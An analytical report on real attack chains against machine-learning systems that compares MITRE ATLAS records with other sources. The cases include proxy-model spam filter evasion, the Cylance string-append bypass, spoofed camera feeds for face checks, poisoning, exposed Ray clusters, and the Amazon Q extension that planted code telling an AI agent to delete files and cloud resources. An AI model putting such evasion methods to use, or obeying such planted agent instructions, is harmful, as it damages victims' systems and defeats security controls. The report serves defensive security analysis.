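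A third account probably describes the same exercise. In the conference talk *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, Anderson (2021) drew lessons from an attack by Microsoft's red team on the company's own machine learning systems. Dark Reading's *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models* reported the details. The company, the aim of disruption, the valid login and the offline preparation all fit the ATLAS case, but the match is an inference because neither the talk's abstract nor the article names that case.

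In the article, the model decides which physical machine should run each piece of software that employees request through a web portal. The red team started with a login, assuming a real attacker could get one by phishing or from a reused password. They found that anyone could read the training data and key parts of the data-collection process, which they used to build a rough version of the model. They worked offline because they didn't know what monitoring Microsoft had attached to the live model. They used the rough version to find requests that would lead the live model to put too much work on one machine. They then logged in through a different account, made those requests, and ran programs that used a lot of processing power and memory, leaving too little for the other software on the same machine.

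| Point | ATLAS record | Dark Reading's account |
|---|---|---|
| Login | The team used a valid account | The team started with a login and later used a second account |
| What they found | The model file and training data | The training data and parts of the data-collection process |
| What they prepared the attack on | The target model | A "poor man's" copy that probably differed from the target |
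| How they reached the live system | An exposed interface | Requests for computing resources from the second account |
| Result | The model misjudged the inputs | An overloaded machine and denial of service to others |

If both accounts describe one exercise and the article is right, the record's label "White-Box Optimization" would not fit, because the team never had the real model. ATLAS's "Create Proxy AI Model" would describe the work better. The advice for defenders would also change, since locking away the model file would have made no difference, but restricting the training data might have prevented the team from building its copy.

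The article also includes a step missing from the record. The record's summary says the aim was disruption, but its last step is a misclassification, after which the team "accomplished their goals". A model that puts software on the wrong machine does not by itself bring down a service. In the article, the demanding programs connect the misclassification to the disruption.

Public sources don't establish which account is right. The journalist may have simplified the talk, a curator may have simplified the exercise, or there may have been two exercises. But in both versions, the team relied on permissions that let it read too much, which fits Anderson's conclusion that access control and permissions remain the most significant protection for machine learning systems.

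### Marking each step by its evidence

A reader can check each step against the available accounts and label it by the basis for including it. A step is *observed* if someone other than the attacker found traces of it, such as in logs or a malicious file. It is *stated by the attacker* if the evidence is the attacker's own account, as in most exercises. It is *inferred by the curator* if no source describes it and the curator added it to make sense of the other steps.

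A case about VirusTotal, a service for sharing malware samples, needs more than one of these marks. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed that someone had submitted many variants of one ransomware family within a short time. The variants had the same compile time, and some could not run. These facts are all observed. The 2020 version of the record adds that the samples poisoned the data used to train detection models. MITRE lists the actor as unknown, so any claim that poisoning was the purpose is an inference.

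The ATLAS file also contains steps that nobody carried out, and these need a fourth mark, *hypothetical*. Words such as "could", "would" and "in practice" usually give them away:

- Researchers showed that they could hide a backdoor in the models inside 54 Android apps. The seventh step of the record has a victim installing an altered app, which "in practice" would have required tampering with the supply of apps.
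- In the MathGPT case, a user obtained the application's key to a paid language model. The eighth step is that the user "could have exhausted" the application's budget.
- In Kaspersky's exercise, the second step is that an attacker could learn from the company's website that it uses machine learning. Kaspersky's own researchers had no need to look it up.

Removing a hypothetical step can leave a gap between the remaining steps of an attack. Without the installation step, the Android case shows that researchers could alter an app and that a visual trigger then fooled the altered app, but not that anyone could have got the app onto a victim's phone.

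The next check is for steps that the record leaves out. The reader looks for the earlier step that supplied each requirement. In the Azure case no step supplied the login because, as the article explains, the team assumed it. In another case, two people in China deceived a face recognition system with a fake camera feed. The *Case Studies Page* described the phones, photos and software involved, but named no victim and no source. The current record adds a Shanghai tax office, a fraud of $77 million and a newspaper article. A reader should check whether the newspaper article supports the technical steps as well as the fraud, because the record may rest on different evidence for each.

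Finally, the order of the steps may come from the way ATLAS presents its techniques. The ATLAS matrix shows tactics as columns, from reconnaissance on the left to impact on the right, and curators who work across it will tend to put the steps in that order. The Azure record does not follow the columns throughout, since it returns to attack staging after model access, but other records contain doubtful sequences. In Kaspersky's exercise, access to the product is the third step, although the researchers used it "throughout this case study". In the Android case, someone places the trigger in front of the camera one step before gaining access to the camera's location. The MathGPT record links the hypothetical spending of the budget to a later denial of service, which the user caused with a separate prompt, without needing the key.

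### Mistakes and biases in choosing labels

Security analysts call matching an account to techniques "mapping". They have more experience of it with ATT&CK, which MITRE used as the model for ATLAS. CISA (2023), the US government's cybersecurity agency, worked with a MITRE-run research centre to update its guide to ATT&CK mapping. The update covers common mapping mistakes and the biases that affect analysts.

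One common mistake is to label a technique before the evidence supports it. An analyst who reads that a team prepared inputs offline might assume that the team had the model file, when it could equally have used a copy of its own. Another mistake is to confuse similar techniques. In the GPT-2 case, researchers rebuilt a language model from public information. The *Case Studies Page* classes this as replication and explicitly not as extraction, which would have produced a closer copy of the original.

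Analysts can also overlook steps outside their own field. In the Azure record, three of the eight steps deal with preparing, testing and using the misleading inputs. Only one sentence covers the exfiltration, in which the team removed the files "via traditional means". That description would not help a defender detect the step. In a talk listed in the programme of MITRE's *ATT&CKcon 6.0* conference in 2025, Billy Purnell of Lloyds Banking Group argued that procedures matter more than techniques, and that vague or inconsistent descriptions of procedures hinder people who build detection tools.

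Other biases shape the original account before the analyst starts, and careful mapping can't restore what that account left out. Researchers are more likely to write up an attack that uses a new trick than one that uses a stolen password, and a company can report only what it can see with its own tools. McAfee, for example, could see the samples on VirusTotal but not the person who sent them.

Labels can also change between releases of a catalogue. In April 2026 MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic, while the ATLAS file from July still has a single tactic of that name. Anyone who combines records from the two catalogues should note which release each label comes from.

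### How far different readers agree

If mapping involves this much judgement, two careful people may label the same attack differently. Bieringer and colleagues tested this for their own reporting scheme. Two of them first coded 16 incidents and revised the questions that gave them trouble. Three of them then used the revised version to tag five incidents from existing databases.

They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which for two coders is the number of tags they share divided by the number of different tags they used between them. If two coders use seven different tags and share five, the index is 5/7, or 0.71. The index can range from 0 for no shared tags to 1 for identical sets. Across the five incidents it ranged from 0.65 to 0.78, with a mean of 0.71, which the team considered good agreement. The coders disagreed most about how to classify harm, a subject in which two of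 them had much less background than the third. They also disagreed about whether an incident could happen to other systems.

The team also had ChatGPT tag incidents from the AI Incident Database. ChatGPT's agreement with the human coders was about 0.55, and the team concluded that language models should only support human coders. Models have improved since, so the figure is a weak guide to how well a current model would do.

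The human result is probably close to a best case, because the coders had helped to design the scheme. It also comes from only five incidents. The scheme records details such as the type of model, its intended use and the harm, but the test did not cover the choice of ATLAS techniques or the links between steps.

Readers can measure their agreement on those links in the same way, by drawing the graph separately and comparing the arrows. The Azure graph above has 11 links, counting dotted ones. A second reader who assumed that each step in the record depended on the one before it would draw seven links, five of which are also in the graph. The two readers would have drawn 13 different links in total, so the index would be 5/13, or 0.38, even though they agreed on all eight steps.

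## Attack chains against classifiers: spam filters, malware detectors and face recognition

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as spam and legitimate email. In three of the older ATLAS cases, people defeated a classifier in a working system. One group of researchers attacked Proofpoint's email filter, another attacked the antivirus product Cylance, and a criminal group attacked face recognition in China. The disclosures, vendors' replies and press reports contain details missing from the ATLAS records, and in the Cylance and face recognition cases they contradict ATLAS on an important point.

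### Proofpoint: exposed scores and a copied filter

The Proofpoint attackers were Will Pearce and Nick Landers, who presented their work at a security conference in 2019. PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, a copy of the ATLAS record, labels the case an exercise and names Silent Break Security as their employer.

Proofpoint's filter scored each incoming email and wrote details of the score into the headers, the technical lines that most readers never see. Outsiders can't normally read headers that a recipient's filter adds, but Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains how an attacker could get the scores without an account or a stolen password. If someone wrote to an address that didn't exist, the filter might score the message and pass it on to the customer's mail server, which would then return it to the sender as undeliverable with the score still attached.

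The researchers trained their copy of the filter on these scores. According to the *Case Studies Page*, they then searched for messages that scored well on this proxy model and used the results to write emails that got favourable scores from the real filter. Once they had enough scores, they could test as many messages as they liked on the copy without sending anything to Proofpoint.

How much the attack achieved is less clear. The vulnerability record mentions better scores "with a goal of delivering malicious emails", which does not establish that such emails arrived. The ATLAS summary, which AVID's *ProofPoint Evasion* (2023) reproduces, goes further and describes the emails as "going undetected by the system".

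Proofpoint rated the flaw low in severity, at 3.7 out of 10, for three reasons. The copied score was an interim value in one engine, and the product did not use it directly to block spam. That engine checked only for spam, not for viruses. Most customers also ran a newer engine that updated its scoring continuously and separately for each recipient, so a batch of old scores would be a poor guide to it. Proofpoint had an interest in playing the problem down, but these are specific points about how the product worked. Neither its reply nor the *Case Studies Page* gives the number of emails that reached an inbox. The case is good evidence that an attacker can use a copy to learn how to get better scores from a live filter, but weak evidence that malicious email got past a complete installation.

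Proofpoint advised customers to block the attack at its first step, either by having the filter reject mail to addresses that don't exist, which would stop the returned messages, or by removing the scores from the headers. The company thought that removing the scores would not make the filter less effective.

Proofpoint could stop publishing its scores, but some products, such as translation services, have to give users the information that an attacker needs. The *Case Studies Page* also describes researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who sent sentences to Google Translate, Bing Translator and Systran and trained an imitation model on the translations. They used the imitation to design sentences that made the live Google and Systran websites mistranslate chosen words or leave out whole sentences.

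### Cylance: a bypass found inside the product

Cylance shipped its model to customers, so Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the Australian company Skylight Cyber did not need a proxy model. The product ran on the user's computer and scored programs from −1,000 for the most malicious to 1,000 for the most harmless. In *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), Ashkenazy and Zini describe each stage of the attack and admit that they are "not AI experts".

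They first turned on detailed logging, which showed them the scores. A slightly altered copy of a well-known password-stealing tool scored −852. They then read patents and public talks about the product, reverse-engineered its code and found the model file. The file was encrypted, but they wrote a small program that used it through the product's own scoring component. This program gave the same tool a score of −0.852764, which matched the logged score apart from scale. They could then test files against the real model in private.

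The model turned each program into a list of 7,000 numbers, called features, which recorded properties such as its date and internal structure. It then reduced the list to a single score:

score = f(C × f(B × f(A × x)))

Here x is the list of features, and A, B and C are tables of numbers set during training. The first multiplication turns 7,000 numbers into 256, the second produces another 256, and the third produces one. The function f limits each result to a fixed range. A separate mechanism could then override the score if the program closely resembled one of a few dozen families on a list of exceptions.

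The researchers considered disguising malware as one of the permitted families, but the comparison used thousands of features, and some were very hard to change. They noticed that many features in the main model depended only on whether a program contained certain pieces of text, which are easy to add. The model stored this text as hashes, a kind of fingerprint that is hard to turn back into the original, so they still didn't know what to add. One entry in the list of exceptions named a popular online game, and they guessed that Cylance had also trained the main model to favour it. They bought a copy of the game and added its text to the password-stealing tool, which raised the tool's score from −852 to 999.

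The *Case Studies Page* attributes the bypass to the override mechanism overruling the main model, whereas in Skylight Cyber's account, the added text changed the main model's score. The researchers used the exceptions only to work out which game to try. If Cylance had deleted the list of exceptions, it would have removed that clue, but the main model would still have been vulnerable to the added text.

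The same text worked on other malware without being tailored to it. All ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 got past the model. In a larger test, the model marked 340 of 384 malicious files (88.54%) as harmless after the researchers added the text several times. They also ran some of the modified programs on machines protected by Cylance, which did not stop them. This result is stronger than Proofpoint's because the researchers tested the whole product as well as the model's score.

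The work took about a week, including the writing, according to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. The researchers published on 18 July 2019 without warning Cylance, because they didn't regard the bypass as a software vulnerability. SecurityWeek reported that the company, by then called BlackBerry Cylance, played down the impact, and SC Media reported that it disputed the term "universal bypass".

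The company released a patch three days later. The CERT Coordination Center, a US centre that publicises software flaws, gives the reported success rate as about 85% and the company's own figure as 50% in its notice *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). Even at the lower rate, an attacker with two pieces of malware could expect one to get past the antivirus, and the centre judged the effort low in either case.

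The patch added checks for tampering, made the model less dependent on small groups of features, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Cylance called the flaw "fully remediated". The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop this particular text, but thought the remaining features almost certainly allowed similar attacks. On 7 September, Skylight Cyber reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition. Cylance had told the researchers that the business edition was safe, but they had no way to check. The researchers gave a conference talk the same day, which probably explains why ATLAS dates the attack to September.

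### The Shanghai tax fraud: a video in place of the camera

The third case came out of a prosecution for false invoices in Shanghai. Lan (兰, 2021), in *“人脸识别破解术”成黑产业,护“脸”亟须查缺补漏*, reported it for the Xinhua Daily Telegraph, a Chinese state newspaper. The group wanted to register shell companies on a government platform, which used face recognition to check that the person registering was who they claimed to be. Lan's report supports this chain:

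1. The group bought a high-resolution portrait and the matching identity details for 30 yuan (about $4.60) per person.
2. They used an app to turn the portrait into a video of the face nodding, blinking and opening its mouth. Movements like these help to convince a liveness check, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera.
3. They used a specially altered phone that sent the video to the platform in place of the camera's picture.
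4. The platform accepted the face, and the group registered a company.
5. They got past the face check in a second app, for electronic business licences, and added a clerk through whom they could use the company's licence.
6. They issued false invoices through the company.

The ATLAS version, in PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, leaves out the business licence step between the false identity check and the invoices. This could mislead a defender, because the fraud needed a successful face check on each of two systems.

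Lan's source for the second and third steps is an unnamed suspect. Yuan (袁, 2021), in *虹口检察院通报侵犯公民个人信息犯罪新类型案件*, later reported a very similar account from the prosecutors, who added that the people behind the face videos had been held criminally responsible for misusing personal data. These reports also partly resolve a doubt about the ATLAS record, whose technical steps first appeared in 2020 with no victim or source. They confirm the bought photos, the animated faces and the substitute camera feed, but not every detail of the software.

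They do not confirm the sum in ATLAS's summary, which says, as copied in AVID's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* (2023), that two people "were able to fraudulently collect $77 million". Lan gives the total amount written on the invoices, including tax, as more than 500 million yuan. South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* converted this to $76.2 million and correctly called it the value of the invoices. Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China* cited that article but wrote that the pair had allegedly "netted" the money.

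People who sell false invoices usually charge a small percentage of the face value. Buyers use the invoices to claim expenses that never occurred and so pay less tax. If this group had charged 2%, for example, it would have earned about 10 million yuan, or $1.5 million. Lan's report gives neither the group's income nor the tax that the state lost, so the invoices' face value of $77 million should not be included in any total of losses from attacks on AI.

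The claim that two people carried out the whole attack is also doubtful. The South China Morning Post found a notice in which prosecutors named two defendants, Wu and Zhou, who had been operating since 2018. But Lan mentions several defendants and a member who specialised in defeating face checks, and Yuan says the face specialists helped the invoice sellers and did the same work for other customers. The attack on the classifier was probably a service that the fraudsters used.

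### VirusTotal and Tay: attacks through an open channel

The attackers in the VirusTotal and Tay cases tried to change what a system learned. Both chains began with a channel that let strangers add material, so the attackers didn't have to break in.

The ransomware variants that McAfee noticed on VirusTotal all came from one sample, which someone had altered with an automatic tool. Their code was between 74% and 98% similar. The *Case Studies Page* reports that several antivirus companies began to classify the files as that ransomware, although most of the files would not run. The evidence for the next step, poisoning a model, is weaker, because the page names no model that performed worse afterwards.

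The users who sent abuse to Tay could see its effect in the chatbot's replies and adjust their next message, so they could prepare the attack and carry it out at the same time. The person who uploaded files to VirusTotal could not directly see what any company's model had learned.

### What recurs, and how the criminals differed

| Case | What told the attackers whether they were succeeding | Where they prepared | Strongest evidence of success |
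|---|---|---|---|
| Proofpoint | Scores in email headers | On a copy of the filter | Better scores from the live filter |
| Cylance | Scores from the product itself | On their own computer, with the real model | Malware ran on protected machines |
| Tax fraud | Probably whether the app accepted the face | On altered phones | A prosecution |
| VirusTotal | Perhaps the labels that antivirus companies gave the files | Probably on their own computer | Companies labelled broken files as ransomware |
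| Tay | Tay's public replies | In the conversation itself | Microsoft withdrew Tay |

Scores helped both groups of researchers because a score shows progress that a yes or no would hide. Suppose a filter blocks any email rated above 60 for spam, and changing one word in a spammer's message lowers its rating from 90 to 85. A spammer who sees the score knows to keep the change and look for more like it, but one who sees only that the message is still blocked would think the change had done nothing. A vendor can slow an attack by showing only the verdict, although the Cylance researchers would still have had the model itself.

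Offline preparation matters because the defender can't see it. MITRE classes this kind of preparation as attack staging, and notes in its description of the tactic that offline techniques are "difficult to mitigate". Proofpoint could have noticed someone collecting thousands of scores and later sending unusual emails, but it couldn't see the offline search in between.

The attackers could also reuse their work. The Cylance researchers reduced the game's text to about 60 kilobytes and could add it to almost any malicious program. The face specialists in Shanghai claimed to have defeated apps for government services, security, finance, payments and shopping, at 25 to 300 yuan per job. Lan also found a seller offering phones with the camera already altered for 1,650 yuan each. Because of this reuse, the money or effort spent on one attack is a poor measure of how hard the method was to develop.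 The first Cylance bypass took skilled people several days, but the next attacker only had to copy the text.

Unlike the researchers, who spent their time studying a model, the criminals just gave it a false picture. They could also buy what they needed. A Chinese newspaper report on face-swap fraud, *多地现“变脸”诈骗案* (2022), describes a different gang, in the city of Hefei, that sold face videos for 2 to 10 yuan each. Dealers supplied sets of photographs showing identity cards and their owners, and these sets had already changed hands several times.

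The chains also end at different points. Pearce and Landers stopped at a better score, and Ashkenazy and Zini stopped when malware ran on a test machine, so defenders have no later steps to study in those cases. For the Shanghai group, passing the face check was an early step. They still had to register a company, get control of its licence and find people who wanted false invoices. A bank or tax office could have interrupted these later steps even after the face check failed, for example by looking for new companies that suddenly issue large numbers of invoices.

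Publication also made a difference. Cylance had a patch out three days after the researchers published, whereas the Shanghai scheme had been running since 2018 by the time prosecutors announced the case in January 2021. Only one of the five cases was a profitable criminal attack chain, so this comparison can't establish how criminals usually behave.

### Whether any attacker needed gradients

A gradient shows how much a tiny change to each number in an input would raise or lower a model's score. Anyone who has a copy of a neural network can calculate its gradients, and academic researchers often use them to find small changes that fool a model. The attackers in the five cases didn't need this method.

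Using gradients would have been most natural in the Proofpoint case, because the researchers owned their copy of the filter. The *Case Studies Page* says only that they searched for suitable messages "algorithmically", so they may have used gradients. They could also have tried different words on the copy and kept the ones that improved the score, which requires no knowledge of how the copy works inside.

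The researchers who attacked Cylance's malware detector had its neural network on their computer, so conditions were close to ideal for a gradient attack, but they used a guess about a game instead. They could have used gradients to find the most influential features, but gradients would not have revealed the text behind the hashes, which they needed.

The Shanghai group didn't need to know how the model calculated its score, and neither the VirusTotal nor the Tay attack involved calculating changes to an input. Zhang Xudong, a product manager at the Chinese company RealAI, told Lan that attacks on face recognition mainly used fake faces to get past the liveness check. Zhang thought adversarial examples, inputs designed to exploit the model's own errors, were a growing threat.

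RealAI had good reason to take that threat seriously, because its researchers had designed a pair of glasses from a single photograph and used them to unlock 19 models of smartphone in 15 minutes. Other teams also optimised inputs against a model in exercises from the same period. MITRE's red team trained a proxy on public data and used it to design a patch that made a commercial face identification service misidentify someone. According to the ATLAS record, the Azure red team also used white-box optimisation. These methods work on real products, but the criminals in Shanghai had a cheaper method that also worked.

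### Evasions of deployed classifiers in 2025 and 2026

None of the 14 newest cases in MITRE's ATLAS file (numbers 47 to 60) is an attempt to get past a spam filter, malware detector or face recognition system. Most involve language models and agents, but other sources show that attacks on classifiers have continued.

The clearest recent examples are again face recognition frauds in China. In March 2026, police in Qingdao broke up a network that had made more than 50,000 face videos, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used for Large-Scale Identity Fraud in China* (2026). Fraudsters used the videos to pass face checks and register fake accounts. The OECD's short summary doesn't name the apps or give a success rate, so it is better evidence that this fraud happens than of how the steps of the attack fit together.

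Asia Business Daily's *Stole 10 Million Won with a Single Photo* gives more detail about a case in Changsha, reported in August 2026. Other people stole the victims' photos and personal information and passed them to a university student, who turned the photos into videos. To reset the victims' payment passwords, the student needed both the videos, to pass a face check, and authentication codes. Money launderers then took the money and paid the student a share in cryptocurrency. The court sentenced the student to one year and ten months in prison.

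The method has developed since the Shanghai fraud. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that a red team at the biometrics company iProov, working in a test environment, got through the kind of identity check that banks use for new customers. PromptRiskDB's *Live Deepfake Image Injection to Evade Mobile KYC Verification* describes a face swap that ran live, whereas the Shanghai group had prepared its videos in advance. The substitute camera also worked on an ordinary phone, so a defender who relied on detecting altered phones would have missed it.

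The recent evidence on malware detectors comes from researchers. In *Training Specialist Models*, Avery (2025) trained a small language model to write programs that hide malicious code from Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, a security product for company computers. The model learned first from about 53,000 examples and then by trial and error against Defender, which cost about $1,350 in computing. The training required Defender's responses but no knowledge of its internal workings. Outflank's *Training Specialist Models* (2025), the accompanying post from Avery's company, announced that anyone could download the model.

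The programs got past Defender about 8% of the time, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI malware can now evade Microsoft Defender* (2025). Even a low success rate can be useful to an attacker with a private copy of Defender, who can test programs on it and discard the failures before attacking anyone. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance, 50 attempts would produce at least one success about 98% of the time (1 − 0.92⁵⁰). Defender combines machine learning with other kinds of detection, so the result doesn't establish that a classifier failed.

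The same caution applies to *Accelerating EDR Evasion with LLM-Driven Analysis* (Chester, 2026). Chester gave a language model the files of Cortex XDR, a similar product from Palo Alto Networks, and had it work through them in a loop. The language model recovered seven detection models and built programs for scoring files with them offline, much as the Cylance researchers had done by hand. The detection models were collections of decision trees, which sort a file through a series of yes-or-no tests, so the usual gradient methods would not apply directly. But the evasion Chester demonstrated exploited an exception in the product's written rules and did not fool any of the seven models.

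## Attack chains through servers, cloud accounts and software supply chains

The attackers in the classifier cases had to get an input past a model or change what it learned. Someone who breaks into the machine that holds a model can instead reach the model file, the training data or the computing power directly. Most of these break-ins use methods older than machine learning. A useful question about each one is which step, if any, would make no sense against a system without a model.

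### Clearview AI: a code server with open registration

Clearview AI lets police officers photograph a person and search for matches among a reported 3 billion images copied from social media. In April 2020, Whittaker (2020) reported in TechCrunch that Mossab Hussein, chief security officer at spiderSilk, had found the company's source code on a misconfigured server. The ATLAS record and Biometric Update's *Server misconfiguration leaks source code for Clearview AI biometrics apps* support this chain:

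1. The code repository had a password, but the server let anyone register as a new user.
2. With a new account, Hussein could read the source code, secret keys and credentials for cloud storage.
3. The credentials opened the storage, which held finished and unreleased versions of Clearview's apps, as well as the 70,000 videos.

Clearview could have stopped the attack at the first step by closing registration. If it had instead kept the credentials out of the repository, Hussein would have seen the code but not the stored data.

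MITRE adds two more steps, the only ones specific to machine learning. Adversaries "could have downloaded training data", and later versions of the app "could have been compromised". Nobody is known to have done either. MITRE also claims in its summary that a criminal with access to the training data could make the deployed model misidentify people at will. That would work only if Clearview trained its model on the stored videos, the credentials allowed changes as well as reading, and Clearview retrained on the altered files. The record doesn't show that any of these conditions was met.

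Clearview's founder, Hoan Ton-That, said that the server had exposed no "personally identifiable information, search history or biometric identifiers", according to IAPP's *Misconfigured server exposes Clearview AI’s internal data*. The accuracy of his claim depends partly on who appeared in the videos, and the record does not identify them. AVID's entry again only repeats MITRE's summary, so it does not resolve the question.

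### ShadowRay: computing clusters without a login

Ray is free software that spreads a large computing job, such as training a model, over a cluster of machines. Users submit jobs through an interface, and Ray runs whatever code a job contains. In the versions attackers first exploited, the interface did not check who submitted a job. This is convenient on a closed network, but if the cluster is reachable from the internet, a stranger can run programs on it.

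The first public account of such attacks, Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*, appeared in March 2024. The attackers looked for exposed clusters and submitted jobs to them. Records of past jobs show that they copied files of scrambled passwords. They also installed cryptocurrency miners and opened connections that let them keep sending commands.

Oligo found much more on the compromised machines that the attackers could have used, including database passwords and access tokens for OpenAI, Slack and the payment company Stripe. Some machines held tokens for Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. An attacker could use one of these to replace a company's published model with a malicious version. That would be the first clearly machine-learning-specific step in the chain, but MITRE says only that the tokens "could allow" it.

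Oligo counted hundreds of compromised clusters. It did not name the victims but said their fields included education, medicine, cryptocurrency and video analysis. It estimated that the machines and computing power that "might have been compromised" were worth almost $1 billion. MITRE's summary omits the "might" and gives this as the value of "the compromised machines". Oligo put the rent of the most expensive type of machine at $858,480 a year, so $1 billion would rent about 1,165 of them for a year. The estimate does not measure losses, and the victims' extra bills and the attackers' earnings are unknown.

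MITRE dates the start of the campaign to 5 September 2023, but this date is also uncertain. Oligo chose it because an internet address used by the attackers had been accepting connections since then. The first mining program Oligo noticed dated from 21 February 2024.

### The second wave

In November 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, described new attackers using the same weakness. The two researchers, who work for Oligo, thought the campaign might have begun in September 2024. Its chain was longer:

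1. The attackers sent harmless test jobs to many addresses. Any server that ran one contacted the attackers and so revealed that it was open.
2. They submitted a malicious job to each open cluster.
3. They used Ray's own scheduler to run their code on every machine in the cluster.
4. They mined cryptocurrency, often with only about 60% of the processing power so that the owners would be less likely to notice, and shut down rival miners.
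5. They stole the login for a production database from one victim's settings.
6. They used captured clusters to search for more open ones.

The third step was easier than it often is in an intrusion. An attacker who has taken over one machine usually needs another password or flaw to reach the next, but Ray is designed to send code to all the machines in a cluster.

One captured cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. Another server gave access to a 240-gigabyte archive of a company's source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz wrote that the attackers could have stolen models, but did not show that any were stolen. The researchers counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first wave. That count includes decoys set up to attract attackers, and only a portion of the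 servers were confirmed as vulnerable or compromised.

Lumelsky and Elbaz described the campaign as using "AI to attack AI", because comments in the malicious code suggested that a language model had written it. The attack would have worked the same way with hand-written code, and it did not interfere with any model's output.

The attackers recovered quickly from attempts to stop them. The code-hosting site GitLab removed their account on 5 November, and five days later they were distributing their programs through GitHub. When GitHub blocked them on 17 November, they had a new account within two hours. Closing the exposed interface would have been more effective, but each victim had to do that separately.

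Most of the evidence on both waves comes from Oligo, which sells a product for detecting such attacks. SecurityWeek's *Two-Year-Old Ray AI Framework Flaw Exploited in Ongoing Campaign* also attributes its account of the second wave to Oligo, so it is not independent confirmation.

### Was the missing login a vulnerability?

Researchers reported five flaws in Ray in late 2023. Anyscale, which maintains Ray, fixed four but disputed the fifth, the lack of a login. It said that Ray is meant to run code and that the documentation tells users to keep clusters on a protected network. Anyscale agreed that checking who submits jobs would be useful, but said the check would be complicated to build and might break existing systems.

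Oligo replied that many users did not know about the risk. Some ready-made setups could expose Ray's control panel to the internet by default, and industry experts whom Oligo consulted had not heard of the job interface. The public catalogue of software flaws rated the missing login 9.8 out of 10 for severity but marked it "disputed". Many security scanners skip disputed entries, so a company could get a clean scan and still have an open cluster.

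Anyscale is right that a correctly isolated cluster was safe from strangers but, as Oligo argues, a warning in the documentation did not lead enough people to isolate theirs. The second wave was larger and came more than a year and a half after the first disclosure, which strengthens Oligo's case. GitLab's advisory on the flaw now links to a page on token authentication in Ray's documentation, which suggests that Ray has since added some form of login.

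### LLMjacking: selling access to someone else's models

Criminals can also profit from a model without breaking into the machine it runs on. In May 2024 the security company Sysdig reported a scheme it called LLMjacking. According to MITRE's record, the attackers got into victims' systems through a known flaw in Laravel, a toolkit for building websites. There they found credentials for cloud accounts that included paid access to language models.

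The attackers then took the first step specific to machine learning, checking which models each account could use and whether its owner was recording prompts. Next, they set up a relay that let other criminals use the models at the victim's expense. Sysdig estimated that this could cost a victim up to $46,000 a day. The attackers stole access without changing how the models worked.

### AML.CS0028: a poisoned container that nobody deployed

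Companies often package a program in a container image, a file that holds the program and everything it needs to run. They store these images in a registry, and their servers fetch them from there. If the program uses a model, the image may include it. An attacker who can write to the registry could therefore replace the model without breaking into the servers that run it.

The security company Trend Micro contributed a case on this danger to ATLAS in 2025. MITRE labels the case an exercise, although Trend Micro announced it as "based on a real-world data poisoning attack". The company's own research does not support that description. In *Silent Sabotage*, Oliveira and Fiser report that they found the exposed registries before attackers exploited them, and that they tampered with a model only in a mock-up they had built.

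The record has nine steps. The researchers carried out the first four on real systems:

1. They searched the internet and found 8,817 private registries that required no login.
2. They downloaded images from them.
3. They found 1,453 different models inside the images.
4. This gave them full access to the models, including some for face recognition.

The other five describe what an adversary could do: obtain a company's intellectual property, change the numbers in a model, change the model's structure, put the altered image back under its old name, and cause wrong results once a server fetched that image.

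The link between the two halves is weaker than it appears in MITRE's summary. According to the summary, about 70% of the registries "allowed write access". Oliveira and Fiser inferred this figure from how the registries answered web requests, and did not try to upload anything. In support, they cite an independent researcher who did try to upload harmless images, and succeeded with 3,719 of 4,569 open registries (81%). Many registries would therefore very likely have accepted a poisoned image, but neither study tested whether anyone's servers would then have fetched and run it.

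MITRE's record dates the case to 26 September 2023, which is wrong for at least part of it. Oliveira and Fiser write that they found no AI images in 2023 and 480 in the year of the new study.

Finding models in the images was the first step specific to machine learning. It happened on real registries, but the models were altered only in the mock-up. PromptRiskDB, which copies ATLAS's data, therefore lists compromising a container registry as "demonstrated" rather than "realized". An attacker with write access might prefer to put ordinary malware in the image, which would require no knowledge of models. Altering the model makes more sense for someone who wants the system to keep running but give wrong answers, for example by making a traffic camera report innocent drivers.

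### Malicious packages and model files

In another supply-chain attack on AI software, someone uploaded a malicious package to the main public library of Python software in December 2022. It had the same name as a component of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models, and the installation program fetched the malicious package instead of the real one. For five days, people who used that program to install the test version of PyTorch on Linux also installed code that copied login keys and personal files and sent them to the attacker. No step in this chain is specific to machine learning, so the same trick would work with a toolkit for building websites.

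In an attack from February 2025, two models on Hugging Face contained malicious code, which the security company ReversingLabs found. The models were in a file format that can run code when someone loads them. Hugging Face scans for such code, but its scanner could only check files that it could read to the end. The attacker had apparently damaged the files on purpose, so that the malicious code ran before loading failed. Hugging Face removed the models and changed its scanner.

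MITRE calls this an incident, but the record names no victim. The last three steps in the record are conditional, starting with a user who relies on the site and loads one of the models. The models' names did not resemble those of popular models, so it is unclear why anyone would have chosen them. The attacker may have uploaded them to test the scanner.

Researchers at Palo Alto Networks later showed one way a malicious upload could reach victims. When an author deletes a Hugging Face account, the account name can become available again. The researchers registered such names and uploaded malicious models under the deleted models' titles. Google's and Microsoft's model catalogues still pointed to those titles, and the researchers' code ran on services deployed from both catalogues. This was an exercise, so the threat actor's upload and the route to a victim come from different cases.

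In July 2025, someone attacked Amazon Q, Amazon's AI assistant for programmers, through an extension that brings it into a code editor. The attacker used an access token with excessive permissions to add code to the extension's public repository, and Amazon included the code in a release four days later. If it had run, the code would have started an AI agent on the programmer's computer and told it to delete files and cloud resources. Amazon acknowledged the problem six days after the release and soon withdrew that version. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, stated in its disclosure, which MITRE quotes, that the code was "unsuccessful in executing due to a syntax error".

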